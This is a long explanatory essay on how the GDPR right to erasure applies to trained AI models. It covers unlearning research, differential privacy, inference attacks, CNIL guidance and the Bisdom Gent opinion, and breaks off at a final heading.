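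Another argument for deleting a model is that it can still do harm after its training data is gone. If a company trains a model on leaked patient files to predict addiction, deleting the files helps the patients, but the company can still use the model to predict addiction in other people.

In Europe, Juliussen and colleagues get partway to this result through Article 17. They argue, as quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, that a person can request full retraining because it is the only method proven to guarantee that the data are gone. This argument has force when a model has memorised something about the person, but a model that holds none of the person's data has nothing to erase.

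Even a successful request of this kind would not remove a generalisation, because the retrained model would learn it again from other people's records. Similarly, the Everalbum order allowed the company to train a new network on other people's faces. Both remedies remove a particular set of weights, but the pattern will return if the developer can learn it from data it may lawfully use.

### Recital 162 and the pattern that relates to nobody

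Recital 162 of the GDPR supports the objection that a generalisation relates to nobody, because it treats the result of processing for statistical purposes as "not personal data, but aggregate data". A developer could argue that a model's weights are such a result, since training combines many records and discards most of their detail.

But under the recital, a statistical purpose also implies that nobody will use the result, or the underlying personal data, to support measures or decisions about a particular person. A statistics office that publishes the percentage of teenagers who play games meets this condition. Austrian Post did not, because it calculated its group probabilities to rate named people. A face recognition network would also have difficulty meeting it, since its users want to identify individuals.

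A company that fails the condition can hardly rely on the GDPR's special rules for statistics, including the exception to erasure in Article 17(3). But failing it does not turn the company's patterns into personal data, because that still depends on the definition in Article 4(1), which a recital cannot override. The figure "30% of men in their fifties in this district want the party's advertising" does not identify any of those men, even if the company plans to use it on them.

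It seems better to say that the figure becomes personal data when the company applies it to someone, which is how Custers and Vrabec treat the gamer statistic. One could argue that it already relates to these men, because information can relate to people through its purpose and the company's purpose is to evaluate them. But then it would relate to every man of that age in the district, including those who move there next year. Custers and Vrabec accept that it may be hard to determine when a group profile begins to apply to an individual. For example, if only one man in his fifties lived in the district, the figure would be about him from the start.

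The objection is also weaker for a model's weights than for a published percentage, because weights that have memorised someone's phone number are not fully aggregated. The objection therefore applies to the patterns in a model but not to the records the model has memorised.

### Other people's data and a shared product

A pattern learned from 10,000 people's data does not belong to any one of them. If John could have it deleted, he would be deciding for the other 9,999, some of whom may have consented and may want the product to work.

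The practical consequences would also be severe. If a photo app has a million users and 0.1% of them withdraw consent each month, the developer receives 1,000 requests a month, or about 33 a day. If each request required the developer to delete any model trained "in part" on that person's photos, no model would last a day. Even handling the requests in monthly batches would require 12 full retrainings a year. Graßhoff and colleagues add that when developers update a model continually, each version depends on the ones before it, so a request about one version affects all its successors.

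Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule. Under the words "in whole or in part", a developer who trained a network on 2 million unlawfully collected photos would lose it, and so would a developer who mistakenly included 20 unlawful photos among 2 million, or 0.001% of the total. The disproportion can be much greater with large language models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so a 130-token post would be one part in 100 billion.

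Supporters of the remedy compare it to disgorgement, under which a wrongdoer gives up the profits of the wrong. Wilf-Townsend answers that disgorgement requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain, and an amount in proportion to it. A rule that ignores how much the unlawful data contributed satisfies neither requirement. He does not reject model deletion, but he wants courts to consider the company's knowledge and fault, compare the harm to each side and to third parties, and ask whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

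### Unlawful collection from thousands, or one withdrawal

The argument for deletion is convincing in a case like Everalbum's. The company had built a specialised tool, and much of the tool's value probably came from photos it had used deceptively. It matters little that the network's general patterns didn't relate to any particular person, because the FTC was not enforcing anyone's right over them. The objection about other people's data is also weak, since the other users had been misled too.

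A European authority could reach a similar result, but not by combining individual erasure requests. HmbBfDI relied on its power to order the erasure of personal data under Article 17. If a network contains no personal data, Article 17 does not clearly help, and the authority would have to base its order on the unlawful training instead. The European Data Protection Board accepts such an order if it is proportionate.

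Now suppose John agreed to let a photo app train its network on his pictures, and later withdraws his consent. The training remains lawful, so the developer has no unlawful gain to give up, and deleting the whole network would punish it for something it was allowed to do. John can have his photos and template deleted unless the developer has another legal ground for keeping them. He has a claim on the network only if it has retained something about him, and removing one person's photos from a large training set usually has little effect on the rest of what the network has learned.

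The harder cases fall in between. One example would be a hospital's neural network for detecting eye disease, trained on 100,000 scans, 50 of which a clinic supplied without a legal basis. Those 50 patients have a stronger complaint than John, because nobody should have used their scans. But deleting the network could delay treatment for other patients, and the scans probably added little to its accuracy. If the network has not memorised them, the rule from the Alexa order would suit this case better than deleting the network. The hospital would delete the 50 scans, train the next version without them, and use the existing network until that version was ready.

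## Experiments: what a model still infers after records are removed

Suppose 1,000 shoppers bought a skin cream, and the retailer knows from its baby registry that 300 of them were pregnant. Its model gives every new buyer a 30.0% chance of being pregnant. Anna, one of the 300, then has her record erased, and the retailer retrains the model from scratch without it. The estimate falls to 299 out of 999, or 29.9%. If Anna buys the cream again next year, the retrained model gives her a 29.9% chance of being pregnant, the same as it gives a customer who was never in the data.

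In this example, retraining completely removes the influence of Anna's record on the figure. The guess about her remains because the other 999 records support it almost as well as the original 1,000 did.

Deletions change the estimate noticeably only when the people who leave are unlike those who stay, or when the group is small. If 100 buyers leave and 30 of them had been pregnant, the figure goes from 300 out of 1,000 to 270 out of 900, which is still 30%. If instead only 150 of the pregnant buyers leave, it falls to 17.6%. If only four people had bought the cream, two of them pregnant, removing Anna alone would cut the estimate from 50% to 33%, so a pattern drawn from a group that small is close to being information about her.

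### Differential privacy and the smoker

Differential privacy, which the European Data Protection Board treats as evidence that a model is anonymous, rests on the same distinction between what a dataset reveals about people in general and what one person's record adds. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains it with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding may also help her if she stops smoking because of it.

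The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, taking part in the study can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.105. If Mary's insurer has a 20% chance of raising her premium when she stays out of the study, the chance must be between 18.1% and 22.1% when she takes part. The finding about smoking might raise the chance to 80%, but it would do so whether or not she took part, and the definition allows that.

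A standard way to protect a simple count is to add random noise. One person can change the number of pregnant buyers by at most one, and with ε at 0.1 the noise averages about 10 in either direction, so the retailer might work with 307 or 291 instead of 300. That hides whether Anna is in the data, but the estimate stays near 30%.

The protection weakens for groups. For 100 people together, the factor is e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which is too large to be a practical limit. If the limit stayed tight for groups, the model could learn nothing from them.

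NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as quantifying the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. It does not cover the risk to people whose information doesn't appear but to whom someone applies the results. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), points out that differential privacy limits the influence of training data but does not carry out a later request to remove particular information. A retailer that trained its model with differential privacy would have a good argument that the weights hold almost nothing about Anna. It would still have to delete her registry entry if she had a ground for erasure, and differential privacy does not determine whether the retailer may apply the 30% to her.

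### Attacks that turn out to be guesses

An attribute inference attack tries to fill in a missing detail about someone in a model's training data. The attacker knows most of that person's record, such as age, sex and occupation, and uses the model's answers to work out the rest, such as a diagnosis. High success rates can be misleading. If 95% of the patients in a dataset do not have diabetes, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 95% of the time without using the model.

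*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares attribute inference attacks with imputation, which predicts a missing value from the person's other details and general statistical patterns. On census records and Texas hospital records, imputation was more accurate than three existing attacks and about as accurate as a fourth. The researchers concluded that, on these measures and in these settings, attacks that see only a model's outputs do not seem to add a significant privacy risk beyond imputation. This finding does not cover attacks that examine the inside of the model, which the paper also studies.

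For an erasure request, the useful comparison is between people in the training data and similar people outside it. An attacker's guesses about Anna's pregnancy are evidence that the model has retained something about her if they are correct much more often than guesses about women whose records the retailer never had, but not if they are correct no more often. Earlier work that reported only an attack's accuracy could not distinguish these cases, so a regulator should be careful about relying on it. The comparison is little help in assessing harm, because an accurate guess can hurt Anna wherever it came from.

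### Removing a record and suppressing an answer

Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large model for every request, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as unlearning. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, distinguish three kinds:

- Exact methods match the result of retraining at a lower cost. The best known, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the retailer had divided its 1,000 shoppers into ten shards, it would have to retrain only the model for Anna's shard, starting from the last copy it saved before her record came in. The copies take up a lot of storage, and each model learns from fewer records.
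- Approximate methods adjust the trained model. Gradient ascent, for example, runs the usual training step backwards, shifting the weights in the direction that increases the error on the data to be forgotten. This is cheap, but only tests can suggest that it has worked.
- Certified methods come with a mathematical limit, modelled on differential privacy, on how far the adjusted model can differ from a retrained one. Many depend on assumptions that neural networks do not meet.

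The standard for all of these is the retrained model. A method that succeeded completely would therefore leave Anna with the same 29.9%.

Domingo-Ferrer and his colleagues argue that the law doesn't require removing all of a person's data's influence on a model, because anonymised data falls outside the GDPR. In their method, the developer first trains a model on a protected version of the data, then continues training on the originals to regain accuracy. When someone requests deletion, the developer returns to the first model and repeats the second step without that person's record. One way to protect the data is to shuffle identifying details among at least k similar people, so that an outsider has at most a 1 in k chance of linking a record to the right person.

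The legal argument is open to question. Ausloos and colleagues held that anonymising data does not satisfy an erasure request. The European Data Protection Board's standard is also that the chance of a correct link must be insignificant, and with k set to 10, a 10% chance is hard to call insignificant. Shuffling also leaves the sensitive details unchanged. If all ten women in Anna's group were pregnant, an outsider could infer that she was pregnant without knowing which record was hers.

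The term "unlearning" is also confusing because people use it for two different aims. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal from suppression in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Removal takes particular records out of the training data so that they cannot affect the new model's weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, or blocks them with an output filter, but may leave the records' influence in place. Removing records does not guarantee that the model will stop producing those outputs.

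They cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed images, as evidence that removing material from training data does not reliably stop a model from producing similar output. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but do include people's own photographs, some probably taken at Disney theme parks. The model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked.

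They apply the same reasoning to health. A developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of people who resemble her. Someone then types in her address and a few demographic details, and the model's output reveals her health status. As with the guess that John lives in Melbourne, the developer has none of her records left to remove.

A developer that uses a filter to stop a chatbot from calling Anna pregnant has to keep some information about her, because the filter must recognise her name and the subject. California's new deletion law expressly allows a business to keep a minimum of information for a similar purpose. Article 17 has no such provision, though a developer could plausibly argue that it needs to keep her name to comply with her request.

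Bogen and colleagues suggest matching the method to the complaint. If a system has generated and stored a guess about someone's health, the person may expect the company to delete it. If the model has stored no guess but can make one when a user supplies enough details, suppression may be more suitable. If the person objects only that the developer used her records without consent, removing them may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about her from properly obtained data. This approach fits the European cases well, since Austrian Post had to delete its ratings but not the survey results behind them. It remains a proposal, and the researchers note that the application of Article 17 to models is still debated.

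### A city that no training example named

The retailer's records included which shoppers were pregnant, but a model can also learn a fact that appears in none of its training examples. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on facts about five places with meaningless names such as "City 50337". The 25,225 training examples gave distances and compass directions between these places and known cities at least 2,000 km away, with random error added to the distances, and none identified City 50337 as Paris.

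In principle, three distances are enough to locate the unknown city. The first places it on a circle, the second usually leaves two possible points, and the third shows which is correct. The researchers then asked the models to name the unknown cities without showing them any distances. Ten fine-tuned models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

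The prompt held no clues, unlike in the experiment where GPT-4 worked out where Reddit users lived from comments in its prompt. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt and did no fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task. It could combine the evidence only when fine-tuning on it had changed the model's weights.

Another of their tasks comes closer to Anna's case, because the evidence was statistical. They trained models on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so deleting any one flip would have made almost no difference to what a model inferred. The probabilities that the models later gave for each bias identified the right coin in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4.

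Performance was unreliable, especially on complicated tasks, and the researchers had built their datasets to contain the hidden fact many times over. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to manage the much harder deductions that would matter for safety. That is less reassuring now, because GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and current models are far more capable than either. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the work to models that use facts stated in earlier training data to draw conclusions about examples they are given later.

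Treutlein and colleagues studied cities and coins, so applying their findings to people needs some care. Suppose a developer deletes every page that gives John's address but keeps a dozen posts in which he mentions how long he takes to walk to various stations. A model might combine the walking times and work out which street he lives on. Those posts are about John, so they are his personal data as much as the address was, and his request can cover them if he has a ground for erasure. But the developer would have difficulty recognising them, because a search for his street name would find none of them.

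The experiment therefore supports a wider search for John's data. The model also needs the map of the city to turn walking times into a location, but John has no right to have the map erased because it is not about him.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Researchers have also deleted a fact from a model and checked whether it could still be deduced. In an example from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), the fact to delete is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model can still produce the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can deduce the deleted fact. Wu and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can no longer be deduced from the facts the model retains.

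Researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 details such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They fine-tuned four language models on these facts, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 relationships, one at a time.

To block a deduction, a method has to remove a certain set of facts. Recall was the share of that set it removed, and accuracy was the share of the other facts that the model kept. If blocking a deduction means removing ten facts and the method removes eight, the recall is 0.8. No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. In the best result, gradient ascent removed one fact about a family from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with a recall of at least 0.8, but the model kept only 77% of the other facts.

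The damage was worst for facts closely related to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the jobs, birthplaces and birth years, but only about 60% of the family relationships. Removing just the target fact, without preventing the model from deducing it, was much easier and reduced accuracy only slightly.

These were small models that had learned invented facts, and rules about families have more exceptions in real life. The rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child fails when he has a child from an earlier relationship. Someone who applied it to Camila might record a false statement about her, which would still be her personal data.

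A model's confidence in a real fact can also vary. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that tests which ignore this can overstate how well unlearning works. They propose using a powerful language model as an adversary to try to recover the deleted fact through related ones.

Several members of the same group then tried to choose which supporting facts to remove (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Making LLMs Truly Forget*). They used two open models from early and mid-2026, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and facts about characters in the Harry Potter books. For each model, they picked 100 target facts with the most chains of other facts leading to them. One target might be that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from Arthur Weasley being the father of both.

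Their method searches the model for such chains and looks for the cheapest set of facts that breaks every one, which mathematicians call a minimum cut. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two ways to deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child:

- Camila's husband is Xavier (0.9), and Wyatt's father is Xavier (0.6).
- Camila has a daughter, Rosa (0.8), and Wyatt's sister is Rosa (0.5).

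Removing one fact from each chain is enough. The pair with the lowest penalty, 1.1, is "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Wyatt's sister is Rosa", so the developer can keep the other two facts.

Wang and colleagues compared this with removing only the target, and with removing the target and every supporting fact they had found. The results below are for gradient ascent. The first score for each model has a maximum of 1 and measures how much unlearning weakened the chains. The second is the share of nearby, unrelated facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

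| What the researchers removed | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby facts unchanged | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target fact | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| The target and the minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Removing all the supporting facts made Gemma change its answer to every nearby question and lowered its score on a general reasoning test from 0.81 to zero. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left many chains partly intact. Qwen did better, with high scores in all three settings, partly because removing the target alone had already disturbed the facts around it.

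The method worked less well as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning techniques on Qwen, the score for weakened chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. A developer that receives 1,000 requests a month would pass 200 within a week. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may miss more chains for the additional targets. On Gemma, their search produced 1,376 usable chains, while a search of a reference database compiled from the books produced 2,794. A developer handling a private person's request would have no such database to check against.

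However, these were deliberately hard cases. The books and the writing about them contain many connections between the characters. Most people's families appear in far fewer documents, so there may be only one or two chains of inference to break.

The minimum cut poses a legal problem because it doesn't take into account whose data it removes. In the example, it removes two facts about Wyatt and his relatives and leaves the two that name Camila in the model. Article 17 gives her a right over data "concerning him or her", so a developer acting on her request should start with the facts that name her, even though this means removing more than the minimum. She could argue that "Wyatt's father is Xavier" also concerns her because of its effect. But Wyatt may want that fact to stay, and the Irish exam ruling left open whose wishes prevail when they conflict.

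These experiments blocked the deduction about Camila by removing facts about particular people. This worked only because the deduction needs those facts. None of the experiments removed the rules about husbands, fathers and children that every deduction about her also depends on, which a model learns from many families. The guess about Anna needs only one fact about her, that she bought the cream, so after the retailer has deleted her old record, a new purchase is enough to produce the guess again.

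### When a deletion exposes someone else

Retraining after a deletion can reveal information about the person whose record was deleted. Suppose the retailer publishes its estimate, and it falls from 30.0% to 29.9% on the day Anna leaves. A reader who knows that there were 1,000 buyers, and that she was the only one to leave, can conclude that she was pregnant. If she had not been, the new figure would have been 300 out of 999, which still rounds to 30.0%.

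In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) accept that people may take this risk with their own data when they ask for deletion, but they are concerned about the people whose data remains. They give the example of a median, the middle value in a list. Suppose five people owe €10,000, €20,000, €30,000, €40,000 and €50,000, and a lender publishes the median debt, €30,000. Alice, who owes €50,000, has her record deleted. Four values remain, and if the lender's program reports the lower of the two middle values, it now publishes €20,000. Alice has learned the exact debt of someone who did not ask for deletion, and she could not have learned it without her own request.

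The median already reveals one person's debt before any deletion, so Cohen and colleagues also constructed a task that a program can perform once with differential privacy. An attacker owns some dummy records, and the number of dummy records determines which questions about the dataset the program answers. Each time the attacker deletes some, perfect retraining makes the program answer a new set of questions. Each set of answers is approximate and fairly harmless alone, but the attacker can combine them all to reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The attacker needs more records for a larger dataset, but that number can grow as slowly as one likes.

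The result is a proof about what can happen in an artificial task. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that anyone has attacked a commercial model in this way, and an attacker would need to see the model's outputs after successive deletions. They also stress that many existing unlearning algorithms may be safe. But the proof undermines the assumption that a method is good for privacy whenever it matches retraining from scratch, the standard most unlearning research uses.

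They propose a different test, under which an observer who sees the results after every deletion should learn nothing more about the remaining people than the first result and the deleted records reveal. The exact median fails this test, but an exact sum passes. If the lender publishes total debts of €150,000 and then €100,000 after deleting Alice's record, the difference reveals only Alice's debt.

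This complicates the legal argument that a person can insist on full retraining because it is the surest remedy. That may be true for Alice, but the GDPR also requires the lender to keep the other borrowers' data secure, and the exceptions in Article 17(3) do not mention other people's privacy. The lender does not have to refuse her request. It can delete her record at once and postpone publishing a new median, or combine several deletions in one update. Cohen and colleagues show that a lender publishing a total can add noise once, to the first figure, and then subtract each deleted debt. The noise still protects the remaining borrowers, however many others leave.

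## Working out what to remove: one request followed from the database to the model

Suppose John has used a shopping app for three years and asks the company behind it to erase everything it holds about him. The app has an assistant that answers customers' questions. To build it, the company took a general language model from another developer and fine-tuned it on past customer service chats. By now the company holds or has passed on:

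- his account, orders, browsing history and chats;
- features, which are numbers calculated from those records for other programs to use;
- the label "gamer" and a score for how likely he is to stop using the app;
- entries in the index that the assistant searches before it answers;
- the fine-tuned model, built on the other developer's general model;
- copies of some of this at advertisers and sister companies.

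*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance for AI developers from the French regulator CNIL, treats requests about training data separately from requests about a model. It recommends that a company tell the person how it has interpreted the request. John should ask about both the training data and the model, because the company could delete his chats from the training data without changing the assistant.

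### The ground, and whether cost counts

John needs a ground for each item. Advocate General Laila Medina compared two of the grounds in her opinion of 1 October 2026 for the CJEU in *Bisdom Gent* (C-12/25). The case concerns a man known as JM, whom the Catholic Church baptised in Ghent in 1955. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase* that JM asked the diocese in March 2021 to delete every reference to him.

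The blog post *So argumentieren die EuGH-Schlussanträge zum Löschen im Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026) explains how Medina compares claims of unlawful processing with objections. A claim of unlawful processing concerns whether the controller ever had a legal basis. An objection concerns future processing, and can lead to the erasure of data that the controller held lawfully until the person objected.

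Suppose the company relied on John's consent to train on his chats, and on its legitimate interests for the label and the score. He can withdraw his consent and object to the label and the score. If the company uses the label for direct marketing, it must stop when he objects, without weighing its interests against his. If it had also inferred an illness from his purchases without his explicit consent, that inference would have been unlawful from the start.

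Any other objection leads to a weighing of interests. Medina accepts that the Church may have a compelling reason to keep baptism records, since it must avoid baptising anyone twice. But she wants the national court to check in each case whether the record is necessary and how refusing erasure would affect the person, according to *Abogada General Medina* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on her opinion. A shop can't rely on religious freedom, so if it argues only that its recommendations work better with John's data, it should find the test much harder to pass than a church would.

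This weighing is also the best legal basis for taking cost into account. CNIL allows a company to consider the complexity and expense of retraining, reasoning that erasure mostly follows from an objection, which requires a balancing of interests. That reasoning works for the label and the score, but less well for the chats, because Article 17(1) contains no balancing test for withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Lawmakers mentioned cost or effort in Articles 17(2) and 19, which deal with telling others about an erasure, so they could have mentioned it here too. To have cost considered for the chats, the company would have to rely on its freedom to conduct a business, a general principle, against a fairly clear text.

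### Records, features and labels

The company can delete the account, the browsing history and the chats from its main database in minutes, and it has to keep only what tax or similar law requires. It may also want to keep the fact that someone bought a games console on 3 May. Medina's opinion helps here, because she would let the register keep showing that a baptism took place at a certain place and time, provided nobody could readily identify the person. On her view, anonymising data can satisfy an erasure request, though Ausloos and colleagues had argued that it does not. The company would have to anonymise the record properly, because a row that gives the minute of the purchase, the price and the postcode could identify John to anyone who has seen his bank statement.

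The features are easy to overlook because they sit in separate tables, often under a customer number. If nine of John's 12 orders were for games, one feature might be 0.75. Another might be a list of numbers describing his tastes, which the app multiplies by a similar list for each product. With invented numbers, if John's list is (0.9, 0.2) and a headset's is (0.8, 0.1), the app rates the headset 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for him. John's list is an inference about him and must be erased along with his records. The headset's list describes a product, and although his clicks helped to set it, as did every other customer's, he has no right to have it erased unless it reveals something about him in particular.

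The company must delete the label and the score too, as the regulators' guidelines on profiling confirm. Many companies recalculate features and scores every night, so if an engineer deletes John's label on Monday but leaves his orders in the table that feeds the calculation, the label will be back on Tuesday. The company therefore has to delete the inputs first, or at least mark his remaining invoices so that the nightly program skips them.

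The training data may be harder to search if the company stripped names and account numbers from the chats before training. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller does not have to keep or collect identifying information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify the person, the right to erasure does not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. For example, CNIL does not expect a developer that has blurred the faces in a set of photographs to keep the originals in case someone asks for deletion.

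John can solve this problem by quoting a sentence from one of his chats or giving an order number he mentioned. The company may not use what he sends for anything else, and it may ask for proof only if it has reasonable doubts that the chat is his. Developers that scrape the web can ask people for the addresses of the pages concerned, and CNIL suggests that they index their data by web address so they can find those pages.

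Under Article 12, the company may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that the request is either. It may also refuse if it demonstrates that it cannot identify John, but it cannot show this if it still has his account number next to each training chat.

The company also cannot easily claim that its old chats are an archive. Article 17(3) has an exception for archiving in the public interest, but Medina would limit it to archiving that serves society as a whole, is based on a legal duty to keep records, and gives public authorities or the public some form of access.

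### The search index

Before the assistant answers, it searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the store includes old support tickets, someone who asks about late deliveries could see John's complaint.

CNIL lists such a knowledge base as a case where a company can technically carry out the request. The company deletes the passages that mention John and the list of numbers that represents each passage in the search. It should also delete summaries and cached answers made from those passages.

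Many search engines mark an entry as deleted and leave it out of the results, but physically remove it only when they next rebuild that part of the index. Until then, an engineer with access to the files can still read it. A short delay is hard to avoid and seems harmless, but a company that never rebuilds the index has only hidden the entry.

Cleaning the index also helps with the next step, since people often can't tell which component produced an answer. CNIL warns that someone may think a model contains their data when the answer came from a web search or a knowledge base. If a third party added the knowledge base, that third party must handle the request. Once the company has removed John's passages, it can query the model with retrieval switched off and see what is left.

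### The model fine-tuned on customers

CNIL considers that tracing one chat's contribution to a model's weights is still a matter for research. Some simpler models, such as support vector machines, are exceptions because they keep certain training records. For a language model, CNIL recommends that the developer write an internal procedure for querying the model with a list of carefully chosen prompts, and tell people what information would help find their data.

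John could first use his right of access to get a copy of his chats. He or the company could then type the start of one of his messages, such as "My parcel went to my sister's flat at", and see whether the assistant completes it with her address. If it does repeatedly, it has very probably memorised the message. A vaguer answer proves little, since the model could have produced a plausible address from other people's chats.

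If the tests are inconclusive, CNIL wants the company to tell John that it used his data for training and that the model may have stored some of it. This is honest, but it leaves him without a remedy.

One of CNIL's examples is close to this case if the tests do find something. An insurer uses a model trained on real claims, and a customer discovers that certain questions make the model output the sum paid to settle his claim. CNIL considers that the company must in principle offer a solution, even though the customer had not objected to being in the training data. CNIL contrasts this with a large language model that correctly describes what certain public figures do. If one of them asks to be erased, the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive.

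The most effective solution is to retrain. For John that means going back to the general model and repeating the fine-tuning without his chats. Suppose, with invented figures, that one round of fine-tuning costs €3,000, while training the general model cost €50 million. If each developer handles 100 requests in one batch, retraining costs the shopping company €30 a request and the general model's developer €500,000 a request. A cost objection that is persuasive for the general model therefore doesn't apply to a small model built on top of it.

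CNIL accepts such batches as long as the company meets the one-month deadline, or the three-month deadline for complex requests that get an extension. Suppose the company releases a new version on the last day of each quarter. If John writes on 2 January, the extended deadline is 2 April, so the 31 March version can leave out his chats in time. A company that retrains once a year would miss the deadline for most requests, and CNIL suggests using an output filter until the next version is ready.

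A new version of the model will still predict that customers who buy headsets are gamers, just as retraining barely changed the estimate that Anna was pregnant. But it will no longer contain information specific to John, such as his sister's address.

### The general model underneath

The shopping company did not train the general model and usually cannot change it. If that model learned something about John from a web page, he has to ask its developer to erase it. He may not know who the developer is, because companies rarely advertise whose model their app uses, but he can ask the shopping company. CNIL says a controller that did not design the model should tell people where it came from.

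The developer will probably begin with Article 11. CNIL accepts that where it is not obvious that a model holds someone's data, the developer can show that it cannot identify people in the model. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this could become "a dangerous loophole". A developer could answer every request by citing the limits of current techniques, and the person would have to prove what the model contains without being able to examine it.

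Their criticism is partly unfair to CNIL. They quote it as finding it generally impossible today for a controller to identify a particular person, but in the full sentence CNIL doubts only that a controller can find *all* the data a model has memorised about someone unless that person supplies more information. CNIL also warns that its view holds only for current technology and that developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse today. A developer that ran no tests, or that ignored prompts John had sent it, could not rely on the guidance.

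The worry remains for people who have nothing to send, because someone who has never seen a chatbot disclose their phone number does not know which question would bring it out. But requiring developers to search harder has drawbacks. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that Article 11 is meant to stop controllers from processing more data merely to identify people, and that attacking a model to find John's data may expose somebody else's. One reasonable compromise would be for the developer to test only for the details John has supplied, and to record what it tried so that a regulator can check.

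Cost matters most at this level, but harm matters too. CNIL weighs the expense of retraining against the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person, and mentions models that falsely present people as criminals or as dead. A developer may refuse a politician who wants to be removed from a description of their office, but would have more trouble refusing John if the model's output revealed his medical history.

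### Whether blocking an answer is erasing

If retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends output filters, provided the company shows that people cannot bypass them. It prefers general rules, such as detecting and replacing personal details in any answer, to a list of people who have asked for erasure. Such a list needs protection, and the filtering can reveal who is on it. If the assistant discusses every reviewer on the site except John, a user may work out that John was in the data and asked for erasure.

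Article 17 uses the word "erasure", however, and *Bisdom Gent* is about what that word means. In response to JM's request, the diocese crossed out his entry but left it legible, and noted that he had left the Church. Belgium's data protection authority found this insufficient in December 2023 and ordered erasure within 30 days. The diocese went to court in Brussels, which referred five questions to the CJEU. One of them, as published on EUR-Lex, was whether it matters that the register is a book with other people's details on the back of each page.

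Medina takes a position between the two sides. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's account, she considers that crossing out data is not erasure if the data stays legible. In her view, the diocese must make the entry illegible to the extent needed to ensure that nobody can readily identify the person, but it does not have to tear out the page and lose the entries on the back.

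A model is a little like that page, since the same weights hold what it learned from many people. In John's case, the opinion suggests that the company need not destroy the model but has to do more than put a line through his data. An output filter by itself seems like the crossed-out entry, because the sister's address is still in the weights and anyone who runs the model without the filter can get it out. Unlearning would come closer to making the entry illegible if the developer could show that nobody can recover the address by rewording the question, but current methods often fail this test.

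The comparison is limited because anyone who opens the register can read a crossed-out name, while text in a model's weights appears only when someone finds the right prompt. The model counts as anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test if extracting the text would take means that nobody is reasonably likely to use, and then there is nothing left to make illegible. A filter can therefore be enough when the address is that hard to extract from the weights, but not when it is easy to extract.

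CNIL describes filters as a way to address certain effects of a model without deleting data from it. Graßhoff and colleagues agree that the data stay in the model, and they see little role for filters beyond emergencies because people have repeatedly circumvented them. It would be clearer to call a filter a protective measure that goes with a justified refusal. John will probably let the matter drop if the company tells him that it has erased his data. If it instead tells him that it has refused to change the model, it also has to give its reasons and explain how he can complain.

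*Löschen aus dem Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026) summarises a position paper in which the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU reply to Medina. The bishops agree that nobody should remove pages from a baptismal register. But they object that the register documents historical facts and is not a list of members, and that distress at a true record should not be enough to force its erasure. A company might argue the same about its sales records. The argument is weaker for a label or a score, which records the company's opinion, not an event.

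The opinion does not bind the judges. They are due to rule in 2027, according to *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (2026), a report on the Catholic news site InfoVaticana.

### Copies and derived models

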